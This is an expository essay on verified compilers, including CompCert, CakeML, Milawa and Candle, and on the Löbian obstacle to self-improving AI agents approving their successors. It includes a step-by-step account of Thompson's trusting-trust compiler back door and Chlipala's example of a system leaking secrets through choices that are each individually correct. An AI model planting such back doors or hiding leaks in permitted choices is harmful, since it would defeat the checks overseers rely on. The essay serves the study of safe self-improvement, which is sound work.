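2. If e is a + b, assume the claim for a and for b. The code for a puts the value of a on S. The code for b then puts the value of b on top of that. `add` replaces the two values with their sum, which is the value of a + b, and S is unchanged underneath.
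3. If e is a × b, the argument is the same with `mul`.

Every expression consists of numbers joined by these two operations, so three cases cover infinitely many expressions. The theorem also doesn't specify which instructions the compiler must produce. A version that works out 2 + 3 in advance and produces `push 5` would need an extra case in its proof, but the theorem would stay the same.

### CompCert

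Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, the French computing research institute, applied this approach to CompCert, a C compiler. They wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and proved it correct there. CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors.

The main theorem, given in CompCert's *Context and motivations*, is that for every source program, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, then whatever that code observably does is something the source program could have done. Observable behaviour includes all input and output, whether the program ends, and whether it ends normally or with an error, but not running time or memory use. A source program can have more than one possible behaviour because the C language sometimes lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate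 parts of an expression, and different orders can give different results.

The theorem also allows the compiler to reject a program. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful. The theorem gives no guarantee for a source program that does something C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

If programmers prove that every possible behaviour of S meets a specification, the theorem implies that C meets it too, so they do not have to repeat the proof for the machine code.

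The version Leroy describes translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. His team proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, which implies that the whole translation does too. For each pass, they defined a relation between the states of the original program and those of the translated program. They proved that whenever the original takes a step, the translated program can take matching steps that restore the relation. The relation works like a loop invariant, except that it describes two programs at once.

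Finding the right relation can be difficult. One pass assigns the program's variables to the processor's few registers, so several variables may have to share one. Leroy's relation requires a variable to match its register only when the program might still read the variable's current value, because at other times the register may hold a different variable.

The full development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Only 14% of those lines describe the compiler's algorithms, while 76% are proof. In Leroy's tests, the compiled programs ran 7% slower on average than those from GCC, a standard open-source compiler, at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower at its second.

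### Checking each translation

Another method, translation validation, checks the compiler's output every time it runs instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate program called a validator compares the source with the compiled code and tries to show that they behave the same way. Whether two programs behave the same way is undecidable in general, so any validator must sometimes reject a correct translation.

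A validator can also be wrong. To rule this out, one can prove that whenever the validator accepts a source program and its compiled code, the two behave alike. Leroy observes that an unproved compiler combined with a validator proved in this way gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. The combination either produces correct code or reports an error. In a related method, proof-carrying code, the compiler supplies each program with a proof that the code meets a safety specification.

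Choosing registers is a version of graph colouring, in which two connected points may not have the same colour. Good methods for this are complicated and hard to prove correct, but a finished colouring is easy to check by looking at each connection. CompCert therefore lets unproved code choose the registers, then checks the choice with a short validator that has been proved correct. If the check fails, compilation stops.

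The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, validate GCC's output to extend their proof to the kernel's binary code. They had also tried CompCert, but the kernel ran more slowly, and because CompCert's proof is in a different logic, they could not be certain that it made the same assumptions about C as their own. A validator only has to handle the programs people actually compile, which suits a single kernel. A proved compiler takes more work at the start but covers all later programs without further proof.

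### What testers found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The testers compile it with several compilers and run each result. If the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one in the minority. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from ensuring that each program has only one correct result, because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that it leaves to the compiler.

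Researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had bugs too, but not in its proved parts. Six were in the stages that prepare the C code for the verified compiler, and one of them made CompCert evaluate a comparison involving −1 as false when it was true. Another problem arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions that exceeded the limit, but the assembler, which converts instructions to binary, rejected them. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to some of the faulty stages. Yang and colleagues then tested the version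 under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it compiled a program incorrectly. This is strong evidence that this version correctly compiled the kinds of program that Csmith could generate, which did not include floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which he set to make heavy use of an optimisation that CompCert had lacked in 2011. He found no wrong code from CompCert in either test. GCC, with its optimisations turned off, made one mistake in the first million programs and none in the second. Leroy replied that Csmith had helped him find cases in which newer parts of CompCert stopped with an internal error, which is consistent with the theorem.

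By July 2019, LLVM could also compile a million of Csmith's programs overnight without a failure. The programs from one generator resemble one another, so once developers have fixed the bugs that it can trigger, a clean run provides less evidence about whether other bugs remain. The result therefore does not show that LLVM had become as reliable as a proved compiler.

Researchers have also found bugs while trying to extend the proof. CompCert's theorem originally covered only programs compiled as a single unit, but most large C programs are compiled as separate files and then linked. Researchers extending the theorem to separate files found that version 2.4 could compile such a program incorrectly. One file set a variable to 1 and then wrote 0 through a pointer defined in another file. The pointer pointed to the same variable, but CompCert's analysis missed this, and the program printed 2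 instead of 0. The theorem was correct, but people were using the compiler in a way the theorem did not cover.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the known problems in CompCert and two extended versions of it, and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. For example, one extended version printed "and" instead of "nand", the opposite operation.

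They also describe a kind of error that matters more for later versions of a compiler than for the current one. Some of CompCert's internal instructions each stand for several real ones, which may overwrite extra registers. The formal description has to list those registers, and for several processors the list was incomplete. No compiled program appears to have gone wrong as a result, because CompCert never kept lasting values in the missing registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that relied on those registers keeping their values, proved the new compiler correct, and still ended up with one that produced wrong code.

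Coq has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would prove a false theorem about CompCert by triggering such a bug accidentally and not noticing. Their argument depends on the people writing the proof not looking for bugs to exploit, so it is weaker when a program searches for anything Coq will accept.

### The trusting-trust attack

A proof about a compiler's source code may not apply to the binary program people run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this. Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher at MIT, retells the attack in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, using a login program as the example target.

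1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the login program and adds a back door while compiling it.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both changes while compiling that.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs the resulting binary.
4. The attacker restores the compiler's original source code.

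Both programs now have clean source code. But whenever someone compiles the compiler, the installed binary adds the two changes to the new binary, so the back door survives any number of generations. An investigator can find it only by examining machine code.

CompCert is exposed to this attack. Its proof covers the compiler's Coq code, but to run the compiler, its developers convert that code into OCaml and compile it with an ordinary OCaml compiler. If someone had sabotaged the OCaml compiler, the CompCert binary could contain a back door even though the proof was correct. Leroy lists the converter and the OCaml compiler among the things a user has to trust, together with Coq, the formal descriptions of the source and target languages, and the unproved stages. CompCert cannot remove this dependence by compiling itself, because it compiles C and is not written in C.

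### CakeML compiles itself

CakeML is a verified compiler for a language of the same name, which belongs to the ML family of programming languages. Its developers wrote and verified it in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which can make statements about functions and sets as well as about individual objects. CakeML can compile itself, and its developers carried out the compilation inside HOL4. Programmers call this *bootstrapping*. The argument has four steps:

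1. The developers define the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and prove that, for every source program, the machine code it returns behaves as the source does.
2. A tool turns this function into a program P, written in the CakeML language, and produces a proof that P computes the function.
3. HOL4 works out what the function returns when its input is P. The answer is a particular binary, B, and the calculation is itself a proof that B is the correct answer.
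4. The theorem from step 1 holds for every source program, so it holds for P. Hence B behaves as P does, and P computes the compiler function, so B is a correct compiler.

The result is a theorem about the bytes of the compiler. No existing compiler translated P, so none could have passed on a back door of the kind Thompson described. However, HOL4 is also compiled, and a sufficiently devious attacker could have tampered with the compiler that built it to make HOL4 accept a false proof. CakeML's users also trust the formal description of the processor and the processor itself. Myreen (2021) reports in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that the project has verified several application programs down to their machine code, and in some cases down to the hardware.

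CakeML can compile itself without paradox because its theorem is about what programs do, and the compiler is a program like any other. This supports what Steinhardt wrote in 2013 about analysers that run on their own code. The result is different for a proof checker, because its important property is that the statements it accepts are true.

### Milawa and Candle

Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker, for his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only the basic rules of its logic. Proofs at that level are extremely long, so Davis wrote a series of more powerful checkers, making eleven levels in all. One accepts an entire chain of propositional reasoning as a single step, and later ones accept rewriting and induction.

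Before Milawa switches to a new checker, its current checker must accept a proof that the new one is faithful, meaning that any formula the new checker accepts can also be proved from the basic rules. Milawa does not have to construct that longer proof. The same requirement applies to each checker in the series, and a proof that would have taken millions of lines in one checker can take only a few in the next.

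The later checkers save work, but they can prove only what the basic rules could prove in principle. Faithfulness is also weaker than soundness. It guarantees that any formula a checker accepts has a proof, but not that the formula is true. Because of Löb's theorem, Milawa could not have proved its own soundness.

Davis and Magnus Myreen, one of CakeML's developers, supplied the missing proof using a separate prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp code in its core implement that logic correctly. They combined this with an earlier proof about the program that runs the Lisp code to show that Milawa, running on that program, never reports a false statement as proved. They could prove this in HOL4 because its logic is considerably stronger than Milawa's.

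Candle, which Myreen and others presented in 2022, is a verified version of the HOL Light proof assistant. Users type in ML code, which Candle compiles with the CakeML compiler and runs immediately. The correctness theorem covers whatever they type, because only a small verified core can create an object that counts as a theorem. As with seL4's access controls, the proof is about the code that limits what any program can do.

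Candle's developers also worked in HOL4, which uses essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so they could not prove outright that this logic is sound. Instead, they proved that everything Candle proves is true if there is a universe of sets with certain properties, including at least one infinite set. Most mathematicians accept that such a universe exists, but HOL4 cannot prove it.

John Harrison, who created HOL Light, had approached the same difficulty in 2006 by changing the logic. Within HOL Light, he proved that the logic is sound without the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set. He then proved that the full logic is sound, but had to add an axiom for a larger universe of sets. Similarly, Monniaux and Boulmé cite a proof that Coq's core logic is sound, which relies on standard set theory together with inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that standard set theory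 cannot prove they exist.

| Logic proved sound | What the proof uses beyond that logic |
|---|---|
| Milawa | The stronger logic of HOL4 |
| HOL Light without the axiom of infinity | The axiom of infinity |
| HOL Light in full (Harrison) | An axiom for a larger universe of sets |
| HOL Light in full (Candle) | An unproved condition that a suitable universe of sets exists |
| Coq's core logic | Set theory with inaccessible cardinals |

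None of these assumptions is particularly doubtful, and an engineer has more reason to worry about the processor than about the assumption that inaccessible cardinals exist. The problem would arise in a long series of systems, each of which had to prove the next one sound. If each proof needs a stronger logic than the one it proves sound, the logics get weaker along the series.

### Chlipala's challenge

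Chlipala proposes that researchers use verified compilers to study safe recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly builds better versions of itself. People have used compilers to improve compilers for decades, and faster compiled code saves AI companies money. A compiler is correct if its output program behaves as the source program does, which is an unusually clear standard.

This standard stays the same no matter how many times a compiler compiles itself. If the original compiler preserves behaviour, its compiled version behaves like the original and so also preserves behaviour. By induction, so does every later version. Fallenstein credited Yudkowsky with the same form of argument for a million AI systems, and for compilers it works with ordinary tools. The researchers prove the theorem about the first compiler and apply it again at each step.

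If every version of a compiler must give exactly the same outputs as the one before, later versions can run faster or use less memory, but they will translate every program exactly as the first version did. A compiler whose translations improve from version to version needs a looser standard that accepts any correct translation. For example, it could search for good translations for a fixed time, so that a faster version would examine more possibilities and find better code.

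Chlipala's challenge includes a search of this kind. He asks for a compiler that can compile itself, searches large numbers of alternative programs on many processors in parallel, and comes with a proof that it meets all its important requirements. CakeML already compiles itself, but he thinks existing verified compilers do relatively little searching and have far too little parallelism to resemble the work that now goes into making AI systems run faster.

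He warns that the freedom to choose among correct answers can be dangerous. His main example is an email server that may list a user's messages in any order. A server could meet this specification and still order an employee's messages according to the contents of the boss's inbox, revealing secrets to the employee. A compiler that serves many customers could also hide information about one customer's code in how it translates another's. Each translation would be correct, so a theorem about behaviour would not rule out the leak.

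Information can also leak through running time or the pattern of writes to memory, which the usual theorem does not cover. Chlipala and his colleagues have proved that certain compilers do not introduce timing leaks. Their method requires each run of the compiler to settle on one fixed way of behaving, which may depend only on information that is not secret. Based on this, Chlipala suggests more generally that designers list fixed behaviours they know to be safe and let the system choose one, so that only this choice can surprise them.

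He presents this as the closest thing he has to a reusable principle, but someone still has to establish that every item on the menu is safe. For a compiler, that means showing that a translation preserves behaviour and leaks nothing, and researchers know how to state both properties precisely. Another of his examples is a menu of designs for future factories that all respect human rights, but he does not explain how to specify that requirement.

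Chlipala also says that covering the full scope of AI safety will take more work, and he is not sure whether systems based on deep learning could meet a good definition of alignment at all. He leaves for later essays how to avoid serious mistakes in specifications and how to keep the theorem prover from becoming a source of dangerous bugs. The challenge concerns a single system that improves itself, and leaves out groups of agents that do not fully trust one another.

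### Successors without a source program

Suppose a program that manages a warehouse designs a better program to replace itself. The new program should sometimes order different goods than the old one would, since otherwise it could improve only in speed or cost. A compiler theorem would require the new program to behave as the old one does, which would rule out the improvement the builder wants.

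The builder therefore needs a standard, such as "never let the stock of medicines run out", that allows new decisions but excludes bad ones. Whether a given order meets this standard depends on suppliers, customers and the weather, and on how the new program learns about them, not on a source program. A proof by induction on the source code, like the one for arithmetic, cannot begin, because there is no source expression whose value the new program is supposed to compute.

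The two cases also differ in who decides whether to trust the new program. CakeML does not use its correctness theorem when it compiles itself, and it would produce the same binary without the theorem. Its developers use the theorem to decide whether to rely on the result. In Fallenstein's chain, AI 1 has to make that decision about AI 2, using whatever proof system it has. Milawa does decide for itself whether to adopt a new checker, but it can do so because the basic rules of its logic set a fixed standard for every later level. Faithfulness is not enough for a warehouse program that reasons by proof, because the program has to establish that its successor's orders will turn out well.

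## Why can a proof system not vouch for successors that use the same proof system?

A program that reasons by proof can approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will turn out well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) reduces this problem to a small mathematical model. In the model, a design tiles if an agent of that design approves building another of the same design, which approves another, and so on without limit. The simplest design cannot tile, because of Löb's theorem.

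### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the model has a goal G, a list of possible actions and a proof system T. T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, so it can describe programs and proofs as well as numbers. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G, and otherwise does nothing. In the full version of the model, it may also take an action if it has proved that the action will either achieve G or change nothing that matters.

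One possible action is to build another agent. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar calls the first agent the parent and its successor the child. He says the technical problem is largely independent of what counts as safe, because most of the difficulty is in making any behaviour continue reliably as agents become more capable. G can therefore be almost any goal.

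Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", which is a different claim from φ itself. If φ is "the medicine arrives by Friday", then φ is about a delivery, while □φ is about whether some sequence of symbols is a proof of φ in T.

The parent would like to approve the child by the following argument:

1. The child takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b achieves G. In symbols, if the child takes b, then □(b achieves G).
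2. If there is a proof in T that b achieves G, then b achieves G. In symbols, □(b achieves G) → b achieves G.
3. Therefore every action that the child takes achieves G.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the child's code. This is ordinary verification, like proving that a program never opens an account without checking the password. Step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2. But step 2 is a claim about the reliability of T, and the parent can use only T to prove it.

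If the parent had the child's proof about b, it could check each line and accept the conclusion without assuming anything about T as a whole. However, the child will find most of its proofs later, after learning things the parent does not know. A parent that could find all these proofs in advance would already know which actions the child could take, and the Vingean principle rules this out when the child is smarter. The parent therefore needs step 2 for proofs it has never seen.

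### Two registers

Suppose an agent controls two registers, each storing a whole number. The numbers must sum to 8 and multiply to 12. A correct pair earns one point, a wrong pair loses ten, and leaving the registers empty scores zero. The agent can solve this by writing 2 and 6, since it can easily prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

If the parent wants a child to fill in the registers, what it can prove depends on how the child works:

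| The child's program | What the parent can prove |
|---|---|
| Writes 2 and 6 | The child writes a correct pair |
| Calculates the sum and product of each pair it tries, and writes a pair only if they are 8 and 12 | The child never writes a wrong pair |
| Searches for a proof in T that some pair is correct, then writes that pair | The child writes a pair only if T proves that it is correct |

The first child is easy to verify, but the parent has already solved the puzzle. The second child resembles the validators that check a compiler's output. Its code contains the addition, the multiplication and the comparison, so the parent can prove that it never accepts a wrong pair.

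The third child looks just as safe, and anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic is sound would expect it never to lose ten points. But suppose the parent tries to prove that the child will never write 3 and 5, which sum to 8 but multiply to 15. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so if it also proved that 3 × 5 is 12, it would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the parent can rule out such a proof only by showing that T is consistent. Gödel showed that the parent cannot do this within T unless T is inconsistent.

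The parent can prove the statement "if T proves that 2 × 6 is 12, then 2 × 6 is 12", but only because it can prove that 2 × 6 is 12 without relying on the child.

In this puzzle, the parent can build the second child instead of the third. That works because a program can calculate whether a pair is correct before writing it down. A warehouse program cannot calculate next year's medicine stock, because the stock depends on events that have not happened. If its goal is to never run out, it needs an argument about every future day, and its child would need one too.

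### The suggester-verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the same difficulty in a design closer to how one might build a real system. Their agent has three parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. A suggester, which may be very clever but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility (the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as the default action's. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default one.

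The fallback policy can be as simple as doing nothing, which is unlikely to solve the world's problems but also unlikely to destroy the world. In the register puzzle, this would mean leaving the registers empty. The designers rely on the suggester only to improve on the fallback, and a bad suggester cannot get a harmful action past the verifier unless T proves something false.

The designers can argue that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback policy, because it either takes the default action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. In making this argument, the designers assume from outside the system that what T proves is true.

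Now suppose that the suggester proposes building a child of the same design. Fallenstein and Soares show that the parent can accept the proposal if it can prove three statements in T:

1. The expected utility of building the child is the average value of the actions that the child will take, over all the observations it might make. The calculation also allows for a chance that something interferes with the child, so that it no longer acts as programmed.
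2. If the child always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the parent's default action.
3. Whatever the child observes, its actual action is at least as good as its own default action.

The first two statements are about the world, and the model assumes that the parent can prove them. To prove the third, the parent examines the child's code and finds that the child either takes its default action or has a proof that another action is at least as good as the default. If the child takes the default, the third statement holds trivially. Otherwise, the parent has to infer that the other action is at least as good from the existence of a proof that it is. This inference is step 2 of the earlier argument, so the parent cannot use its own designers' argument to justify the child.

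A Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose default action is to continue as the same kind of agent. Like their own agent, it cannot show that a new version using the same proof system will act well.

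The machine also cannot prove that any particular new version is strictly better than the present one, because it would need to limit how well the present version might do. It cannot set that limit because it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the verifier might accept any policy, and the suggester might happen to propose the best possible one.

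### Löb's theorem and its proof

In a paper of 1955, Martin Löb answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin. His theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and to any stronger system whose proofs a computer can check:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The theorem concerns soundness for one statement at a time. Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language, so T cannot even express the general claim that everything it proves is true. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* begins its discussion of self-verification with this limit. But T can express □φ → φ for any particular φ, and the parent needs it only for statements about the child's actions.

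The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **A.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a finished proof is a calculation, and T can reproduce the calculation.
- **B.** T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Someone who has proofs of "φ implies ψ" and of φ can put them together and add one line to get a proof of ψ.
- **C.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact A again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

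It also requires a sentence L that refers to its own provability. For any φ, a method due to Gödel produces an L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → φ, or in words, "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". The method resembles how the program D in the halting problem receives its own text.

Every line below is a statement that T proves, given the assumption in line 7.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
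| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | This is how we constructed L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so fact A applies |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | By fact B, a proof of L would give a proof of what L implies |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Fact B again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact C |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5: a proof of L would give a proof of φ |
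| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7: if L has a proof, then φ |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows |
| 10 | □L | T has now proved L, so fact A applies |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines are true for every φ, including false ones. They show only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. The assumption in line 7 lets us go from a proof of φ to φ itself, which is enough to complete a proof of L.

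The converse is trivial. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because an implication is true whenever its conclusion is. So T proves □φ → φ for exactly the statements φ that it already proves.

### What the theorem means for the parent

The parent can therefore prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action achieves G. The child's having found a proof doesn't help. If the parent could prove step 2 for all actions at once, T would also prove that every action achieves G, including actions that don't. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the suggester-verifier design, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the child's default action. The parent would then have to conclude that the child's fallback policy is the worst possible.

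Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to T not proving 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel published his theorem in 1931, long before Löb's. Kumar used Gödel's theorem to explain the obstacle to Creighton, since an agent that cannot show its proof system to be consistent cannot show that the actions its successor has proved safe really are safe.

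Löb's theorem also rules out a weaker guarantee that Gödel's theorem might seem to allow, in which the parent proves T sound only for statements about registers, or only for statements about medicine. T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so the parent cannot prove even one useful instance.

The designers also cannot add the missing principle to T as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares explain that logicians can construct a system with an axiom stating that whatever the system itself proves is true. That system is inconsistent, so an agent using it could justify anything.

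Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. At each moment, the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be the same program in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

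An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids this mistake. It cannot infer that its later self's proofs are true, so it cannot complete the argument for waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and any way round it must avoid bringing the paradox back. The informal argument about the button requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, and does not depend on the details of formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares cite a probabilistic system with almost the same paradox.

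### A chain of weaker systems

The parent can still approve a child that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be a standard system, such as Peano arithmetic. To form T₁, we add a soundness statement for each formula φ that contains a variable n:

*For every whole number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n).*

These new axioms concern T₀, while Löb's theorem restricts what T₁ can prove about itself. A parent that uses T₁ can carry out step 2 for a child that uses T₀, because step 2 is now one of T₁'s axioms. We can then form T₂ by adding the same kind of statement about T₁, and so on.

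Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts with T₇, a proof system in a tower built on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the latest agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor by the same argument.

The chain still ends if the first parent starts above all the numbered systems. We can combine the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single system, which logicians label ω, after the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers, with ω coming after every whole number, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A parent that uses the combined system can approve a child that uses any numbered system, but it has to choose a particular one. If it chooses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, the chain will end after a million more generations. Starting at a larger ordinal only postpones this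 choice, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

The countdown is not a serious practical limit on its own. A builder could start with a system numbered a trillion, which would be enough for the billions of rewrites that Fallenstein had in mind. The builder would have little reason to distrust that system, because if Peano arithmetic is sound, so is every system above it in the tower. Each step up adds only the axiom that the system below proves nothing false.

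The more important limitation is that every child must use a weaker proof system than its parent. An agent cannot approve a child that uses the same system or a stronger one, even when it has good reasons to want such a child. The problem also applies to an agent that leaves its own code unchanged, since Fallenstein and Soares treat this choice as building an identical successor.

Working theorem provers also show this difference in strength. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the inference from "provable" to "true" in HOL4, the proof assistant used for CakeML. They distinguished the outer system, where the user works, from the inner system, a formal copy of the same logic. A user of the outer system may accept a statement because the inner system proves it. But this requires a mathematical model of the inner system, and HOL cannot prove that such a model exists without an extra assumption,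 as Candle's developers also found. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory would be enough, and he and Fallenstein showed that such a model exists given a simpler axiom.

The outer system therefore has an assumption that the inner one lacks. This hardly matters for a single inference, but Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to reduce the difference because they were interested in systems that replace themselves, including the replacement mechanism, while always satisfying some safety property.

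### What the weaker descendants cannot prove

A Goodstein sequence shows that an agent near the bottom of the tower loses more than statements about proof systems. To form one, write a number using powers of 2, including in the exponents. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1 again. The sequence continues in this way until it reaches 0. Starting from 3, it is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows:

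| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The sequence grows for a very long time but eventually falls to 0. The number of steps it takes has about 121 million digits.

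Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever the starting number. The proof uses the ordinals in the last column of the table. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, because ω has replaced the base, while subtracting 1 always lowers it. The ordinals therefore fall at every step, even while the numbers grow. Since ordinals cannot fall for ever, the sequence must end. The ordinals are a ranking function, like the variable n in the summing loop, except that they are not whole numbers.

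Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. For any single starting number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot conclude from this that all the sequences reach 0, because that would require it to infer that whatever it proves is true.

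T₁ can make this inference because its added axioms state that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Suppose an agent may install a program only if it can prove that the program answers every request, and a candidate program runs a Goodstein sequence from whatever number a user enters. An agent that uses T₁ can approve this program, but its child, which uses T₀, must reject it.

The example is contrived, because few useful programs depend on Goodstein sequences. But at every step down the tower, the child can no longer prove some of its parent's theorems, including that the child's own proof system is consistent. A long line of successors would gradually become less able to prove that good actions are good, even if each had better hardware and knew more about the world than the one before.

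### Why this differs from undecidability

A system that rejects every change without a proof of safety will reject some safe changes, because some safe programs have no such proof. Steinhardt was willing to accept that loss in 2013, and Fallenstein agreed that the loss was no reason to study Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem applies to successors that act on proofs in the parent's own system, however clear their code is. The third child in the register puzzle, for example, has a short program with no difficult loops. The parent can prove exactly when this child will act, but cannot prove that it will act correctly. Simplifying the program would not help unless the child stopped relying on proofs.

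In the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Paul Christiano wrote that simple arguments like Gödel's show that we cannot prove the desired claims about programs that search for proofs. He said that almost all other interesting frameworks for reasoning are even harder to prove things about. He added that researchers do not need proofs about such programs, and would be happy with justified beliefs reached in some other way.

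Steinhardt's preference for successors that are easy to analyse is still reasonable where such successors are possible. The parent in the register puzzle should build the child that multiplies rather than the one that searches for proofs. Whether the obstacle matters in practice therefore depends on how much useful work successors can do without relying on general arguments of their own, which Löb's theorem does not settle.

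### What the authors claimed

When Yudkowsky announced the draft in 2013, he warned that it had not been reviewed and that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He and Herreshoff had used first-order logic, a standard formal language for making statements about all the objects in a collection, because logicians had already developed many tools for studying self-reference in it. Yudkowsky thought it was a poor way to represent most real environments, apart from the inside of a computer chip. Fallenstein and Soares agreed, but they thought logic was a natural tool for reasoning about a future version's source code, and they expected similar problems in systems not based on formal proof.

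Yudkowsky did not claim that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI. He wrote in the comments that anyone who can build a safe AI was, by default, not troubled by Löb's theorem. He thought it "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem would bring such a system closer, and said the people who eventually build one might solve the problem as a side effect of other work. He defended the work by comparing it to chess. A description of how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot give even that description must be confused about the rules or about what a chess program has to do. He said he could not be certain the comparison was apt.

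One commenter objected that researchers could model a self-improving AI in countless ways, for example as a national economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. He thought the work was a poor use of effort unless MIRI could show that its model was more likely to be relevant than perhaps ten billion others. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model would be useful even if it was wrong, because critics could then state exactly what it lacked. This is a good reason to start with some model, but it does not show that this one deserved priority.

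In another exchange in the comments, someone asked why a calculator does not run into this obstacle, although its memory changes with every sum. One answer was that most programs never reason about how they will develop, and a calculator has no need to. A sufficiently sophisticated agent, however, might seek out information because it expects the information to improve its decisions, which involves judging its own future reasoning.

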